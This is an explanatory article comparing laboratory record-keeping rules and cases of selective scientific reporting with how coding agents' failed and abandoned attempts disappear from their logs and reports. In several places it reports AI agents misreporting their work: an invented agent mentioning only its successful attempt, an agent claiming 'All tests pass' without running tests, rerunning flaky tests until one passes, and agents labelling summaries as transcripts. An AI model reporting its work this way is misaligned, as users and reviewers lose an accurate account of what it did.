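# Recording failed and abandoned attempts in laboratory notebooks and AI agent work logs

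## What counts as a failed or abandoned attempt, and where traces of it remain

A laboratory notebook records what a researcher did each day, why she did it, what resulted and what she plans to try next. *Principles of Record Keeping*, a library guide from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, defines it as "a record of both the physical and mental activity of research". Failed experiments belong in it as much as successful ones, because another person should be able to reconstruct the research from the records. *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health's rules for its own scientists, sets out this aim.

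AI agents now do some of this work too, in software and increasingly in research. An agent is a language model that works on a task through tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of one such coding agent, describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying that repeats until the task is complete. To fix a bug, the agent may run the tests, search the code, make several edits and run the tests again. Failure is an ordinary part of this cycle, because the model uses the error message from one attempt to decide what to try next.

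When the agent has finished, it writes its user a report on what it did, which can be anything from a closing message to a full paper. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a working pattern that has become normal, in which a developer hands over a task, steps away, returns to a message, perhaps glances at the changed lines of code, and moves on. That message may not mention the failed or abandoned attempts.

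### An invented example: the slow query

In a made-up case, a small online shop has a page that lists a customer's past orders, and the database query behind the page takes 2 seconds. The owner asks a coding agent to make it faster. The agent reads the code and says it will first store recent results in memory, then check whether the table lacks an index, and then, if the page is still slow, move old orders into an archive table.

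The agent first tries a cache, writing code that keeps a copy of each customer's order list and serves that copy the next time someone opens the page. One of the project's tests fails because the old copy is missing an order the customer has just placed. The agent then deletes the code.

Then it adds an index, a lookup structure like the index at the back of a book. It writes the command that creates the index into a migration file (a file of changes to a database's structure), runs it on a test copy of the database, and measures the query at 0.2 seconds. All tests pass, but a trial run of the nightly order import takes 8 minutes, up from 5. Both effects are expected. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a common database system, an index spares the system from scanning a whole table row by row, but the system also has to update the index whenever data change, which adds work. The agent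 drops the index and deletes the file.

Last, the agent rewrites the query to fetch only the columns the page displays. The query now takes 0.5 seconds, the tests pass, and the import is as quick as before. The agent keeps this version and never returns to the archive table. Its report to the owner reads: "I rewrote the orders query. It now takes 0.5 seconds instead of 2, and all tests pass."

### Failed, abandoned, reverted, unreported

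An attempt is one try at a task or question, with its own outcome. The shop's agent made three attempts, each involving many tool calls, such as reading a file, changing a line or running the tests. A single tool call is usually too small to count as an attempt, because nobody would ask how it turned out.

The cache attempt was a failed run because the agent carried it out and it missed a criterion, in this case a test. Runs that crash are also failed runs, as are research experiments that work as designed but give an unwanted result.

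The index is harder to classify. It did what the owner asked and was the fastest of the three, but the agent gave it up because of a drawback the owner had never mentioned. An owner whose import runs at night, when nobody is waiting for it, might well have kept the index. It is therefore an abandoned approach, a line of work that someone began and then gave up, whether or not it had failed. The cache became an abandoned approach too, but only when the agent moved on to something else. If the agent had repaired the cache by clearing a customer's copy with every new order, the approach would have continued, with one failed run in it.

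A reverted edit is a change that someone made and then undid, so it does not appear in the final files. The cache code and the migration file are both reverted edits. These labels overlap because one describes how an attempt turned out, another whether work on it continued, and another whether its changes are still in place. A speed test that crashes before changing anything is a failed run with no edit to revert.

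A result is unreported if the report leaves it out, even if the attempt succeeded. The owner never hears of the failed test, the 0.2 seconds or the slower import. Attempts can also run side by side. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the guide to another coding agent, describes an option to generate up to four solutions for the same task, and those the user doesn't choose may have nothing wrong with them.

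The archive table belongs with none of these because the agent planned it but never tried it. It has no outcome, so a report that omits it leaves out an idea but no evidence. The distinction matters when reading Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who use "abandonment" for planned steps that an agent never carried out. In their sense, the shop's agent abandoned the archive table but not the cache or the index, which it built.

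### The records an agent leaves

The agent's work leaves traces in five places, which differ a good deal in what someone could learn from them. The table assumes the agent saved its work to the version history once, at the end.

| Record | Who or what produces it | Cache | Index | Rewrite | Archive table (never tried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before the work | As an intention | As an intention | No | As an intention |
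| Log | The harness, during the work | Yes, with the failed test | Yes, with all timings | Yes | No |
| Version history | The version-control program, when the agent saves | No | No | Yes | No |
| Final files | The agent's edits that survive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Report | The agent, after the work | No | No | Yes | No |

The stated plan may be a few sentences of prose or a task list that the agent fills in through a tool. In the example, the plan includes the two attempts missing from the report but not the rewrite that the agent kept, because the agent thought of it only later. The plan also contains no outcomes, so someone with only the plan could not tell that the agent built and tested the cache but never started on the archive table.

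The log is the record of the agent's tool calls and their outputs. It is valuable as evidence because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, the harness records the calls as the agent makes them, and the agent does not compose the record. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine, and Codex also stores its transcripts locally. Such a file also contains the plan and the report, since those are messages, but only the tool calls and outputs are independent of how the agent chose to describe its work. For the slow query, the log would contain the cache code, the error from the failed test, the command that created the index, the timings and the command that removed the index.

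The shop's log contains all of that, but without labels. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a format for records of this kind, calls for session logs as complete as the harness can make them, and adds that even a full log does not by itself state the outcome. A person reading the shop's log would have to work out which of several dozen calls made up the attempt with the index and where that attempt ended. The reason for giving it up might be missing. If the agent wrote nothing between timing the import and dropping the index, the reader must guess how the two are connected.

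Logs also expire. Anthropic's Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, and users can turn off transcripts entirely. If an attempt left no other trace, deleting its session file removes the last evidence of it.

Version history is the sequence of a project's saved states, called commits, each with a short message. Most software teams keep it with the program Git. The history retains a discarded attempt only if the agent committed it first. If the shop's agent had committed the cache code and then undone it with Git's revert command, the history would contain both the original commit and, according to Git's manual, a new one reversing it. Instead, the agent deleted the code before committing it, which leaves nothing in the history. Commands that throw away uncommitted changes leave nothing either. Git's default revert message identifies the reversed commit but gives no reason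 for the reversal, and the manual strongly recommends that the user add one.

Some agents also keep copies of files. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and can later restore the files without changing the conversation. An edit undone in this way is gone from the project but remains in the transcript. Anthropic describes the snapshots as a way to recover quickly within a session and says they do not replace version control. They do not cover files that the agent changed through shell commands, and they cannot cover databases. A snapshot might therefore preserve some of the migration file, but the index, which existed for a few minutes inside a database, would survive only in the log.

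The final files contain only the new query. A reviewer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to accept the work, can easily take too much reassurance from comparing the old files with the new ones and finding that the changes match the report exactly. The match confirms that the agent made the change it described, but it is no evidence about what else the agent tried, because the report and the files both omit the same two attempts.

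None of these records is quite equivalent to a lab notebook. A researcher might record the index attempt in three lines: "I added an index on the customer column. Query time fell from 2 seconds to 0.2, but import time rose from 5 minutes to 8. I dropped the index because of the slower import and will try rewriting the query." The log contains the activity behind that entry but often lacks the reasoning. The report includes some reasoning but covers only the attempt that was kept.

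### Short, selective and false reports

Every sentence in the agent's report to the shop owner is true. Judging whether anything is wrong with the report requires distinguishing three properties that a report can have separately or together.

Useful reports leave out detail, since a report that went through every tool call would be as long as the log. A report isn't misleading just because it is short. For example, this sentence covers all three attempts: "I rewrote the query after trying a cache, which failed a test, and an index, which slowed the import."

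Selective reporting means choosing what to report by how favourable the outcome looks, without disclosing what else one tried. The report in the example is selective because it covers only the one attempt of three that ended well, and the owner cannot learn from it that there were others. The agent may have done this unintentionally by describing the final files, since the changes that remain in them are mostly the ones that worked. A longer report would be just as selective if it covered only the rewrite.

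A report can mention an attempt without fully describing it. If the agent had written "after looking at other options, I rewrote the query", the owner would know that something came before the rewrite, but not what it was or how it went. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes events that a report omits from events that it mentions in too little detail for a reader to answer questions about them.

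A false report contains a statement that does not match what happened. In one case that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, an agent reported "All tests pass", but the session log shows that it searched the text of the test files and did not run any tests. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, but the report is false because it implies that the agent did, regardless of why the agent wrote it.

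A reviewer can catch false statements by checking each claim in a report against the log. A selective report can pass this check, since every claim in it may be supported. To detect selective reporting, the reviewer has to start from the log and look for attempts that the report leaves out.

The boundary between the two is not always sharp, because an omission can make an account false. US rules on misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service, revised in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), treat some omissions as falsification. The definition of *Falsification* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations includes leaving out data or results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research ...". Those rules do not govern a web shop, but the same test works fairly well there. "I rewrote the query" is still accurate if the agent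 doesn't mention the index. "Rewriting the query was the fastest solution" would be inaccurate, because the agent had measured a faster one.

Anyone who relies on such reports has reason to ask how often agents leave attempts out and what is lost when they do. The shop owner may have lost very little, since she got the faster page she wanted and reading about the failed attempts would have taken time. She may also have lost the chance to choose 0.2 seconds over 0.5 in exchange for a longer import, and the next agent to work on the page may well start by building the same cache.

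## What laboratory rules require, and how far scientists comply

Scientists had rules about unwanted results long before AI agents wrote reports. Under these rules, a laboratory notebook should record everything, while a report can be far shorter but must disclose anything relevant to the result it presents. A scientist can therefore keep a complete notebook and still publish a paper that omits relevant results.

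### Recording everything in the notebook

In its chapter on record keeping, NIH counts preliminary analyses of data and a laboratory's rules for excluding data as research records. The chapter never mentions failed experiments by name, but these categories cover much of the same material. If a scientist analyses her measurements one way, dislikes the answer and tries another way, the first analysis belongs in the record, and so does any rule she used to drop an outlier.

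The chapter on data management goes further, requiring NIH scientists to keep all primary data, including data from experiments "not directly leading to publication", for at least seven years after the project ends. The one exception is "technically problematic data" that someone discarded immediately, though a laboratory should keep every usable image from a confocal microscope. This is sensible enough for a blurred picture, but it means that the person at the microscope decides on the spot whether a problem was technical, and nobody can check that decision later.

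In its training slides, NIH (2014) more explicitly asks for records that include "successful & unsuccessful studies and activities". Teachers pass on the same norm to students. Reed College's *Laboratory Notebooks* describes the notebook as a record of everything the student did, "good and bad", and warns against an overly tidy one that hides mistakes.

NIH also has a chapter on documenting the use of AI, which applies when AI is "integral and particular" to a study. The scientist should then tell the rest of the team in advance, document the use promptly in the electronic notebook, and report it in any publication. Scientists do not usually have to disclose using a language model for learning, brainstorming or scheduling. The chapter also covers "AI co-scientists", systems of several agents that may propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft text. The human scientist remains accountable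 for all of this work.

The details that NIH wants recorded are mostly about the tool. For machine learning, they include the training data, the engine and the steps taken to validate the model. The AI chapter does not mention analyses that an AI system tried and dropped, but the record-keeping chapter probably covers them. If an agent fits five statistical models to a laboratory's data and reports one, the other four look like preliminary analyses, and the definition does not depend on who or what ran them. NIH does not draw this conclusion itself, so a scientist who recorded only the agent's name and what she used it for could reasonably believe that she had complied.

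### Advice against writing "failed" or "abandoned"

Some institutions tell researchers to avoid words that would make an unsuccessful attempt easy to find. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* lists "obvious" and "abandoned" among the words to avoid because of their "tremendous legal significance". An older brochure from the institute explains that such words, applied inappropriately, "can be used against you". The concern is about patents, because nobody can patent an obvious invention, and for most of the twentieth century US law also denied a patent to an inventor who had abandoned the invention. A rival might have used a careless notebook entry as evidence of abandonment.

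The University of York and Indiana University, in nearly the same words, advise against statements like "the experiment failed" in laboratory notebooks. Both want the notebook limited to factual results because opinions could lead to misinterpretation, and they expect that judges and jurors may one day read it.

None of this permits a researcher to leave the attempt out. The National Cancer Institute also tells researchers not to erase mistakes, modify data or tear out pages. A researcher can follow all of the advice by writing "no product after 6 hours at 80 degrees; next run at 100 degrees". That is arguably a better entry than "failed", because it tells the next reader what was tried and what happened. But a reader searching the notebook for "failed" or "abandoned" would miss it, and anyone who did find it would have to know the goal of the experiment to recognise the outcome as unwanted.

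### Rejected runs in drug analysis

The strictest rules apply to laboratories that measure drugs in blood and other samples for regulators. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common technical standards for medicines, adopted guideline M10, *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis*, in May 2022. It covers the measurements that support decisions on a drug's safety and efficacy.

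In each analytical run, the laboratory measures samples from the study's subjects together with calibration standards and quality controls, to which it has added known amounts of the drug. Because the analyst knows how much drug the controls contain, she can judge whether the run worked without looking at the subjects' values. For chromatographic methods, which separate the components of a sample before measuring them, at least two thirds of all controls and at least half of those at each concentration must measure within 15 percent of their known value. If they don't, the laboratory rejects the run and normally prepares all of its study samples again.

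The US Food and Drug Administration's earlier guidance on such measurements, *Bioanalytical Method Validation* (2018), gives a fictitious example of a run in which 67 percent of the controls passed, which was enough overall. But both controls that missed were at the low concentration. With the minimum of two controls per concentration, that meant none of the low ones passed, so the run failed. The laboratory investigated, concluded that the instrument needed recalibrating, and analysed the samples again in a second run, which it accepted. Its report lists both runs, with the reason for the failure beside the first.

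ICH wants the laboratory to write its criteria for rejecting a run in its protocol, study plan or standard procedure. Before the analysis starts, the laboratory should also define the possible reasons for reanalysing a single sample, the number of repeats, and how it will choose the value to report. This leaves an analyst who has seen the results little room to choose between them. If a run's controls fail, she may put it through the instrument again only if she has found an analytical cause.

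ICH is even stricter about comparative bioavailability and bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug, such as a generic and the original, reach the bloodstream to the same extent and at the same rate. In these studies, a concentration that does not fit the expected profile is not an acceptable reason to reanalyse a sample. ICH says that reanalysis for this reason could bias the result.

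For every reanalysed sample, the report must give the first value, the reason for the reanalysis, the new values, the final accepted value and the justification for it. It must also give the number and percentage of samples reanalysed, with totals for each reason. Readers can therefore see whether reanalysis tended to move results in a convenient direction. Comparative bioavailability and bioequivalence studies also need a separate table of values from rejected runs.

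The FDA's earlier guidance asks for much the same, with some differences in what reaches the reader.

| Matter | ICH | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| List of all study runs, with reasons for failure | In the report | In the report |
| Quality-control results from failed study runs | Not in the standard results table, which covers accepted runs | In the report, but not necessarily in the accuracy estimates |
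| Original values of reanalysed samples | In the report, with a separate table of rejected-run values for comparative studies | In the report, beside the new values |
| Failed runs while validating the method | In the table of validation runs | In the validation report; the FDA may request data from failed experiments |
| Trial and error while developing the method | No extensive records | No extensive records, but a note of changes, problems and solutions |

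The last row matters because developing a method involves much of the trial and error. A chemist may try many solvents and settings before one works, and neither body requires a full account of these attempts. This exemption is defensible because the laboratory must then validate the finished method in fresh experiments and report the results. It would be much harder to defend if the laboratory could present its best development run as proof that the method works.

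Drug manufacturers face similar rules when they test a batch before releasing it. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of answers on good manufacturing practice, allows a company to exclude a test result only with a documented and scientifically sound justification. Even then, the original result and the investigation report stay in the batch record that goes to the company's quality unit.

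Before testing a product, a laboratory checks that its instrument is ready, normally by injecting a standard solution. Some companies had used samples of the actual product for these trial injections, which let them see whether it would pass before the official test began and try again if it didn't. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. A coding agent does something similar when it repeats an unreliable test until it passes and then reports only the pass.

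To prevent this, the FDA expects companies to save chromatographic data after each step or injection, including aborted injections, and to investigate and justify the aborted ones. The records must contain all data, including "obvious errors and failing, passing, and suspect data". If an analyst reprocesses a measurement with different settings, the company has to keep each result. Analysts also may not write readings on scrap paper and throw it away after copying them into the notebook. These expectations come from FDA guidance, which is not binding, but many of them rest on regulations that are.

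### When leaving something out becomes misconduct

Outside regulated drug work, nobody expects a paper to list every run. NIH asks that each paper give enough information for an informed reader to assess its validity and for other scientists to repeat the experiments. Authors should give their criteria for including and excluding data, state how often they repeated an experiment, and say whether a graph shows one representative experiment or an average of several. NIH also wants scientists to share good data that they don't publish in a paper, including negative results. Authors therefore have considerable discretion over what a paper reports, but an omission that makes the research record inaccurate counts as falsification.

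A chemist might run the same reaction ten times. A power cut stops the heater in two runs, six runs give yields between 50 and 60 percent, and two give 80 percent. Leaving out the two interrupted runs is ordinary selection, because the reason for dropping them has nothing to do with the yield. A short, accurate report would say that "yields were usually between 50 and 60 percent, and reached 80 percent in two runs". Writing only that "the reaction gives a yield of 80 percent" would misrepresent the research, even though she did measure that yield.

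A full notebook would probably not protect a scientist from a finding of misconduct if her article is misleading, because NIH's definition of the research record includes journal articles as well as laboratory records, progress reports and internal reports. NIH lists the inappropriate exclusion of outliers as an example of misconduct, and says that manipulating data can count even if scientists never publish or present the data.

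Under the rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), a misleading omission can lead to a formal finding of misconduct only if it departs significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community and the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or the government must prove that the allegation is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), and must consider credible evidence of honest error or a difference of opinion.

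If most people in a field report only the analyses that worked, someone who does the same may pass the test of accepted practice. Some of this middle ground falls under what NIH calls detrimental research practices, which can damage research without being misconduct. They include poor care of the research record and "misleading statistical analyses that fall short of falsification".

Destroying relevant records after learning of an allegation counts as evidence of misconduct if the institution can show that the researcher did it knowingly or intentionally. NIH points out that good records can help an innocent scientist, since allegations often arise when others fail to repeat published work.

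### Millikan's oil drops

The best-known dispute over omitted results concerns the American physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron. He sprayed tiny oil drops between two metal plates and timed them as they fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. He used these times to calculate the charge on each drop, which he expected to be a whole multiple of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, claimed to have found smaller charges, which became known as subelectrons.

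Millikan had been open about selecting data in a 1910 paper on an earlier version of the experiment, which used water drops. He graded his observations by quality and told readers that he had discarded one that gave a charge about 30 percent too low. Ehrenhaft then reworked Millikan's published figures to argue that the charges varied, so Millikan had some reason to think that candour would help his opponent.

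Millikan's 1913 paper, *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, reported 58 oil drops. He wrote that this was "not a selected group of drops" and that it represented all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. His notebooks contradict this, because they contain many more drops, often with a verdict beside the calculation, such as "Error high will not use".

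The historian Gerald Holton examined Millikan's notebooks in *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978). In his reading, Millikan's conviction that charge came in equal units helped him judge which observations to trust. Holton did not treat the omissions as fraud. In *Betrayers of the Truth* (1982), the journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade were harsher and presented the case as an example of misrepresentation.

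How many drops Millikan left out depends on which ones are counted. Holton found about 140 drops in the two notebooks. Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, counted 175 in *Millikan's Published and Unpublished Data on Oil Drops* (1981), but 68 of them date from before 13 February 1912, the day of the first drop Millikan published. David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), counted about 100 drops from that day onwards in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2001) and judged that Millikan had abandoned about 25 of them partway through.

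| Which drops | In the notebooks | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both notebooks (Franklin) | 175 | 58 | 117 (67%) |
| Both notebooks (Holton) | about 140 | 58 | about 82 (59%) |
| From 13 February 1912 (Franklin) | 107 | 58 | 49 (46%) |
| From 13 February 1912 (Goodstein) | about 100 | 58 | about 42 (42%) |
| The same period, completed drops only (Goodstein) | about 75 | 58 | about 17 (23%) |

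The popular comparison of 58 drops with 140 or 175 is unfair to Millikan, because his claim covered about two months and the notebooks cover nearly six. The period from 13 February to the last entry on 16 April fits his "60 consecutive days" fairly well. But even on the count most favourable to him, he left out about 17 completed drops, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to have reported "all" the drops from that period.

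Goodstein defends Millikan partly by appealing to context. Elsewhere in the paper, Millikan described the 58 as the drops on which he had made complete series of observations. The disputed sentence comes in a passage about correcting the formula for air resistance, which becomes inaccurate for very small drops. Goodstein takes Millikan to mean that all 58 drops fitted the correction, and that he had not picked any to make it look good. Goodstein also points to sound reasons for rejecting drops, since very small ones jitter as air molecules strike them and large ones fall too fast to time well.

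Franklin tested whether the omissions mattered by recalculating the charge from unpublished drops. The value hardly changed, although leaving drops out had made the measurement look more precise than it was. Millikan's omission of a drop he recorded on 16 April 1912 is harder to excuse. Its measurements agreed well with each other but gave a charge about 40 percent too low, and he wrote "Won't work". Ehrenhaft was claiming to see smaller charges at the time, so readers would have wanted to know about that drop, whatever had gone wrong with it.

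Rejecting poor drops was ordinary selection, and Millikan was right about the electron. His serious fault was writing that he had not selected drops. If he had written that he chose 58 drops out of about 100 and explained how, there would be little to dispute.

Historians could examine the case because Millikan followed the notebook rule, even though his paper broke the report rule. He wrote down the drops he rejected, with dates, timings and often a reason. Caltech kept the notebooks, so Franklin could redo the calculations with the missing drops more than sixty years later. If Millikan had recorded only the drops he accepted, his notebooks would have matched the sentence in his paper.

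### How often scientists leave results out

One famous case cannot show how common the practice is. Researchers have surveyed scientists about what they do, and have compared what scientists planned or carried out with what they published. The surveys usually count people who admit to a practice, however rarely they do it, while the comparisons count studies or outcomes missing from the published record.

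Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed psychologists at US universities for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They invited 5,964 people, and 2,155 responded. To encourage honesty, they told some participants that truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. The size of the donation depended on how people's answers compared with their estimates of how others would answer.

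| Practice admitted at least once | Without the incentive | With the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63% | 67% |
| Selectively reporting studies that "worked" | 46% | 50% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results | 38% | 43% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 28% | 27% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

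The incentive made little difference to how many psychologists admitted to the most common practices, but it nearly tripled admissions of falsification, from a very low level. Perhaps they admitted to selective reporting even without the incentive because they did not think it very wrong. Most of those who admitted to reporting only the studies that "worked" rated the practice as defensible. A misconduct rule that depends on what a research community accepts may therefore fail to cover selective reporting.

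Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticised these figures in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016). The figures count someone who left out one measure in twenty years the same as someone who does it in every paper, and some of the questions also covered harmless behaviour, such as dropping a measure because the equipment was faulty. When Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists more precise questions, and how often they did these things, their estimates were considerably lower. The 2012 figures are therefore better evidence that psychologists were familiar with selective reporting than of how many results were missing.

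The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity asked researchers in all academic fields about their conduct over the previous three years. Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues reported the results in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022). Of the 6,813 researchers who completed the survey, about half said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. The most common was not submitting valid negative studies for publication, which 17.5 percent said they did frequently. Roughly one in seven said they frequently kept inadequate notes of the research process.

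The Dutch survey asked about fabrication and falsification using a technique in which chance determines some of the answers, so an individual "yes" does not prove misconduct. It estimated that 4.2 percent of researchers had falsified something at least once in the three years. All of these numbers are somewhat uncertain because fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and people who cut corners may have been less willing to answer.

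Tracking studies don't rely on researchers' memory or candour. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), by Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits, followed 221 experiments from a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Researchers compete for places and reviewers assess the proposals, so all the experiments had passed a quality check before anyone knew the results. Franco and colleagues could also see from the programme's list which studies existed, including those that were never published.

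Of 48 experiments with null results, meaning no statistically significant support for the hypothesis, researchers published 10 and never wrote up 31. Of 91 experiments with strong results, they published 56 and never wrote up only 4. Journals therefore had no chance to reject most of the unpublished null results. *Neglect Negative Data No More*, a scientist's post on an NIH blog, describes how researchers with limited time take a negative result as a signal to move on and leave the data in a file that hardly anyone opens again.

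Published papers leave out information too. In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* (2016), the same three researchers compared papers from the programme with the original questionnaires, which the programme makes public. About 40 percent of the studies did not fully report their experimental conditions, and about 70 percent did not report all the outcomes they had measured. The second figure is close to the 67 percent of psychologists who had admitted to omitting measures, although it is a share of studies rather than of people.

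In medicine, An-Wen Chan and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004). They checked the protocols of 102 trials, obtained from Danish ethics committees, against the publications. In 62 percent of the trials, at least one main outcome had been changed, added or omitted. They also asked the trial researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the protocols and publications showed that they had.

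## How attempts disappear between an agent's work and its report

An agent may have lost an attempt before it starts writing its report, whereas a scientist who leaves an experiment out of a paper can usually still remember it. A language model works from its context, the text that the harness sends it with each request, and the context has a size limit. An attempt that has dropped out of the context may still be in the log on disk, where a person could find it until the log is deleted.

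The table follows an attempt through Claude Code with its default settings.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Does the agent still see the attempt? | Where someone could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Files with the change | Files without it | Yes, unless the user rewinds the conversation too | Log, sometimes a file snapshot |
| Commit | All edits since the last commit | The files as they stand | Yes | Log |
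| Shortened output | Everything a command printed | An excerpt or preview | In part | Output file, or a repeat of the command |
| Compaction | The conversation so far | A summary and a few current files | Only what the summary mentions | Log |
| Subagent | A helper's whole conversation | Its final message | Only what the message mentions | The subagent's own log |
| Closing report | The agent's context | A message to the user | Yes | The agent or the log |
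| Clean-up after 30 days | Logs and snapshots | Nothing | No | Only a copy made earlier |

### Undoing and committing

When the shop's agent deleted its cache code, its context still contained the edit and the failed test, so it could have reported both.

Users can also undo work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the conversation as well as the files. If the user restores both, the agent continues from an earlier message with no sign of what came after it.

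The menu offers one restore point for each message from the user. The shop's agent made all three attempts in response to a single request, so the owner could return to the state before the cache but not to the state with the index in place. Rewinding also misses changes made through shell commands and most edits by subagents, so parts of an abandoned approach can stay in the project unexplained.

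If the agent had committed each attempt separately, the shop's version history would have kept the cache code and the migration file. But teams often "squash" a series of commits into one before adding it to the main history. The separate commits then remain only on the agent's branch, and Git can eventually discard them once someone deletes that branch.

### Shortened output

An agent may not see all of a failure. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a command's output to a working file and, by default, reads back at most 30,000 characters. If the command failed, the agent gets an excerpt of what was read. If it succeeded but printed too much, the agent gets a preview and the file's location. In a long test run, the agent could see one error and miss another.

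OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex includes a limit on the "tokens stored per tool output" (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). The word "stored" suggests that the limit may shorten the saved log as well as what the agent sees. If so, rerunning the command would recover the missing text only if the code and data had not changed.

The user sees less than the agent does. In a sample session from Anthropic, a test run adds 1,200 tokens to the agent's context, while the user sees a line announcing the tests and the number that passed.

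### Compaction

Compaction replaces the earlier part of an agent's context with a summary. Claude Code does this automatically as the context fills up, keeping what Anthropic says the process "guesses is important". Users can also start compaction themselves and say what the summary should keep.

Right afterwards, Claude Code reads the current versions of up to five of the most recently changed files back into the context. The shop's agent would get its rewritten query back word for word, but its context would mention the cache and the index only if the summary did. Even with a fair summary, the context would hold much more detail about the attempt the agent kept than about the other two.

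Codex works similarly. According to *Context Window Management* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, the model writes a summary and the software drops the raw history, keeping only an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's state but no literal record. Repeated compactions compound the loss, because a later summary can draw only on what earlier ones kept.

All of this affects what the agent sees. When a Claude Code user summarises part of a conversation, the original messages stay in the session's transcript and the agent can still look them up. But if the summary omits a failure, the agent has no reason to look for it. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the local transcripts Codex keeps also include its tool calls.

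### Subagents

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent gives part of its work to. It has its own context and returns only its final message. Subagents are designed this way to keep search results and test output from filling the main agent's context.

If the shop's agent had given the index to a subagent, the subagent might have answered, "An index is unsuitable because it slows the nightly import." The main agent would never have seen the 0.2 seconds, so it could not have offered the owner a choice between a faster page and a faster import.

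Anthropic recommends one type of subagent, the fork, for trying several approaches in parallel. A fork starts with a copy of the conversation, but it too returns only its result. By default, subagents can also start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main agent. A failure in the lowest layer reaches the user only if three subagents and the main agent all mention it.

The main agent may shorten a subagent's message again when it writes to the user. Developers can tell the main agent to pass the message on word for word, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, but that doesn't restore anything the subagent left out.

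The attempts remain in the subagent's transcript, a separate file that compacting the main conversation does not change. The main agent can reopen most finished subagents, with their full history, and ask what else they tried.

### The closing report

In Anthropic's sample session, the agent's closing message is "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." The message would be the same if two earlier fixes had failed.

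This loss is the easiest to undo. While the session is open, the user can ask what else the agent tried, and the agent still has the attempts in its context unless compaction has removed them. But a user who doesn't suspect anything is missing has little reason to ask.

### When the log goes too

A copy of most attempts stays on disk until Claude Code's 30-day clean-up, which can delete the last record of an attempt the agent can't see. The clean-up removes main transcripts, subagent transcripts, file snapshots and the session's scratchpad, a folder where the agent keeps intermediate results and helper scripts. The operating system may clear the scratchpad sooner.

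There are exceptions. As of November 2026, Anthropic normally keeps the transcripts of sessions that a user started or last continued in its desktop app until the user sets a time limit. Users of the command-line version can lengthen the period, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) suggested 99,999 days, or about 274 years. But changing the setting does not restore files already deleted.

Security is also a good reason to delete logs. Claude Code stores them unencrypted, and if a command prints a password, the log will contain it. Anthropic suggests a shorter retention period for users who worry about this.

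Companies could have Codex export a copy of its events to a monitoring system, but OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists this as off by default. The exported event for a tool result also contains only a snippet of the output.

Asking the agent to keep its own record is a weak substitute. In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, Bart Massey (2025) describes giving Claude Code detailed instructions to keep one. He gave up after it either didn't keep the record or wrote summaries and labelled them transcripts. This is only one user's experience with the software of late 2025.

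### Two research projects that ended in rejection

The stages matter more in long projects, where agents fill their context many times. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

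The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to patch a bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personality traits paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

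Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over when its whole approach was failing. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when quick tests of the first method gave some positive results. The detector agent used small tests to rule out six approaches within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it tried nothing fundamentally different and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents were required to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion.

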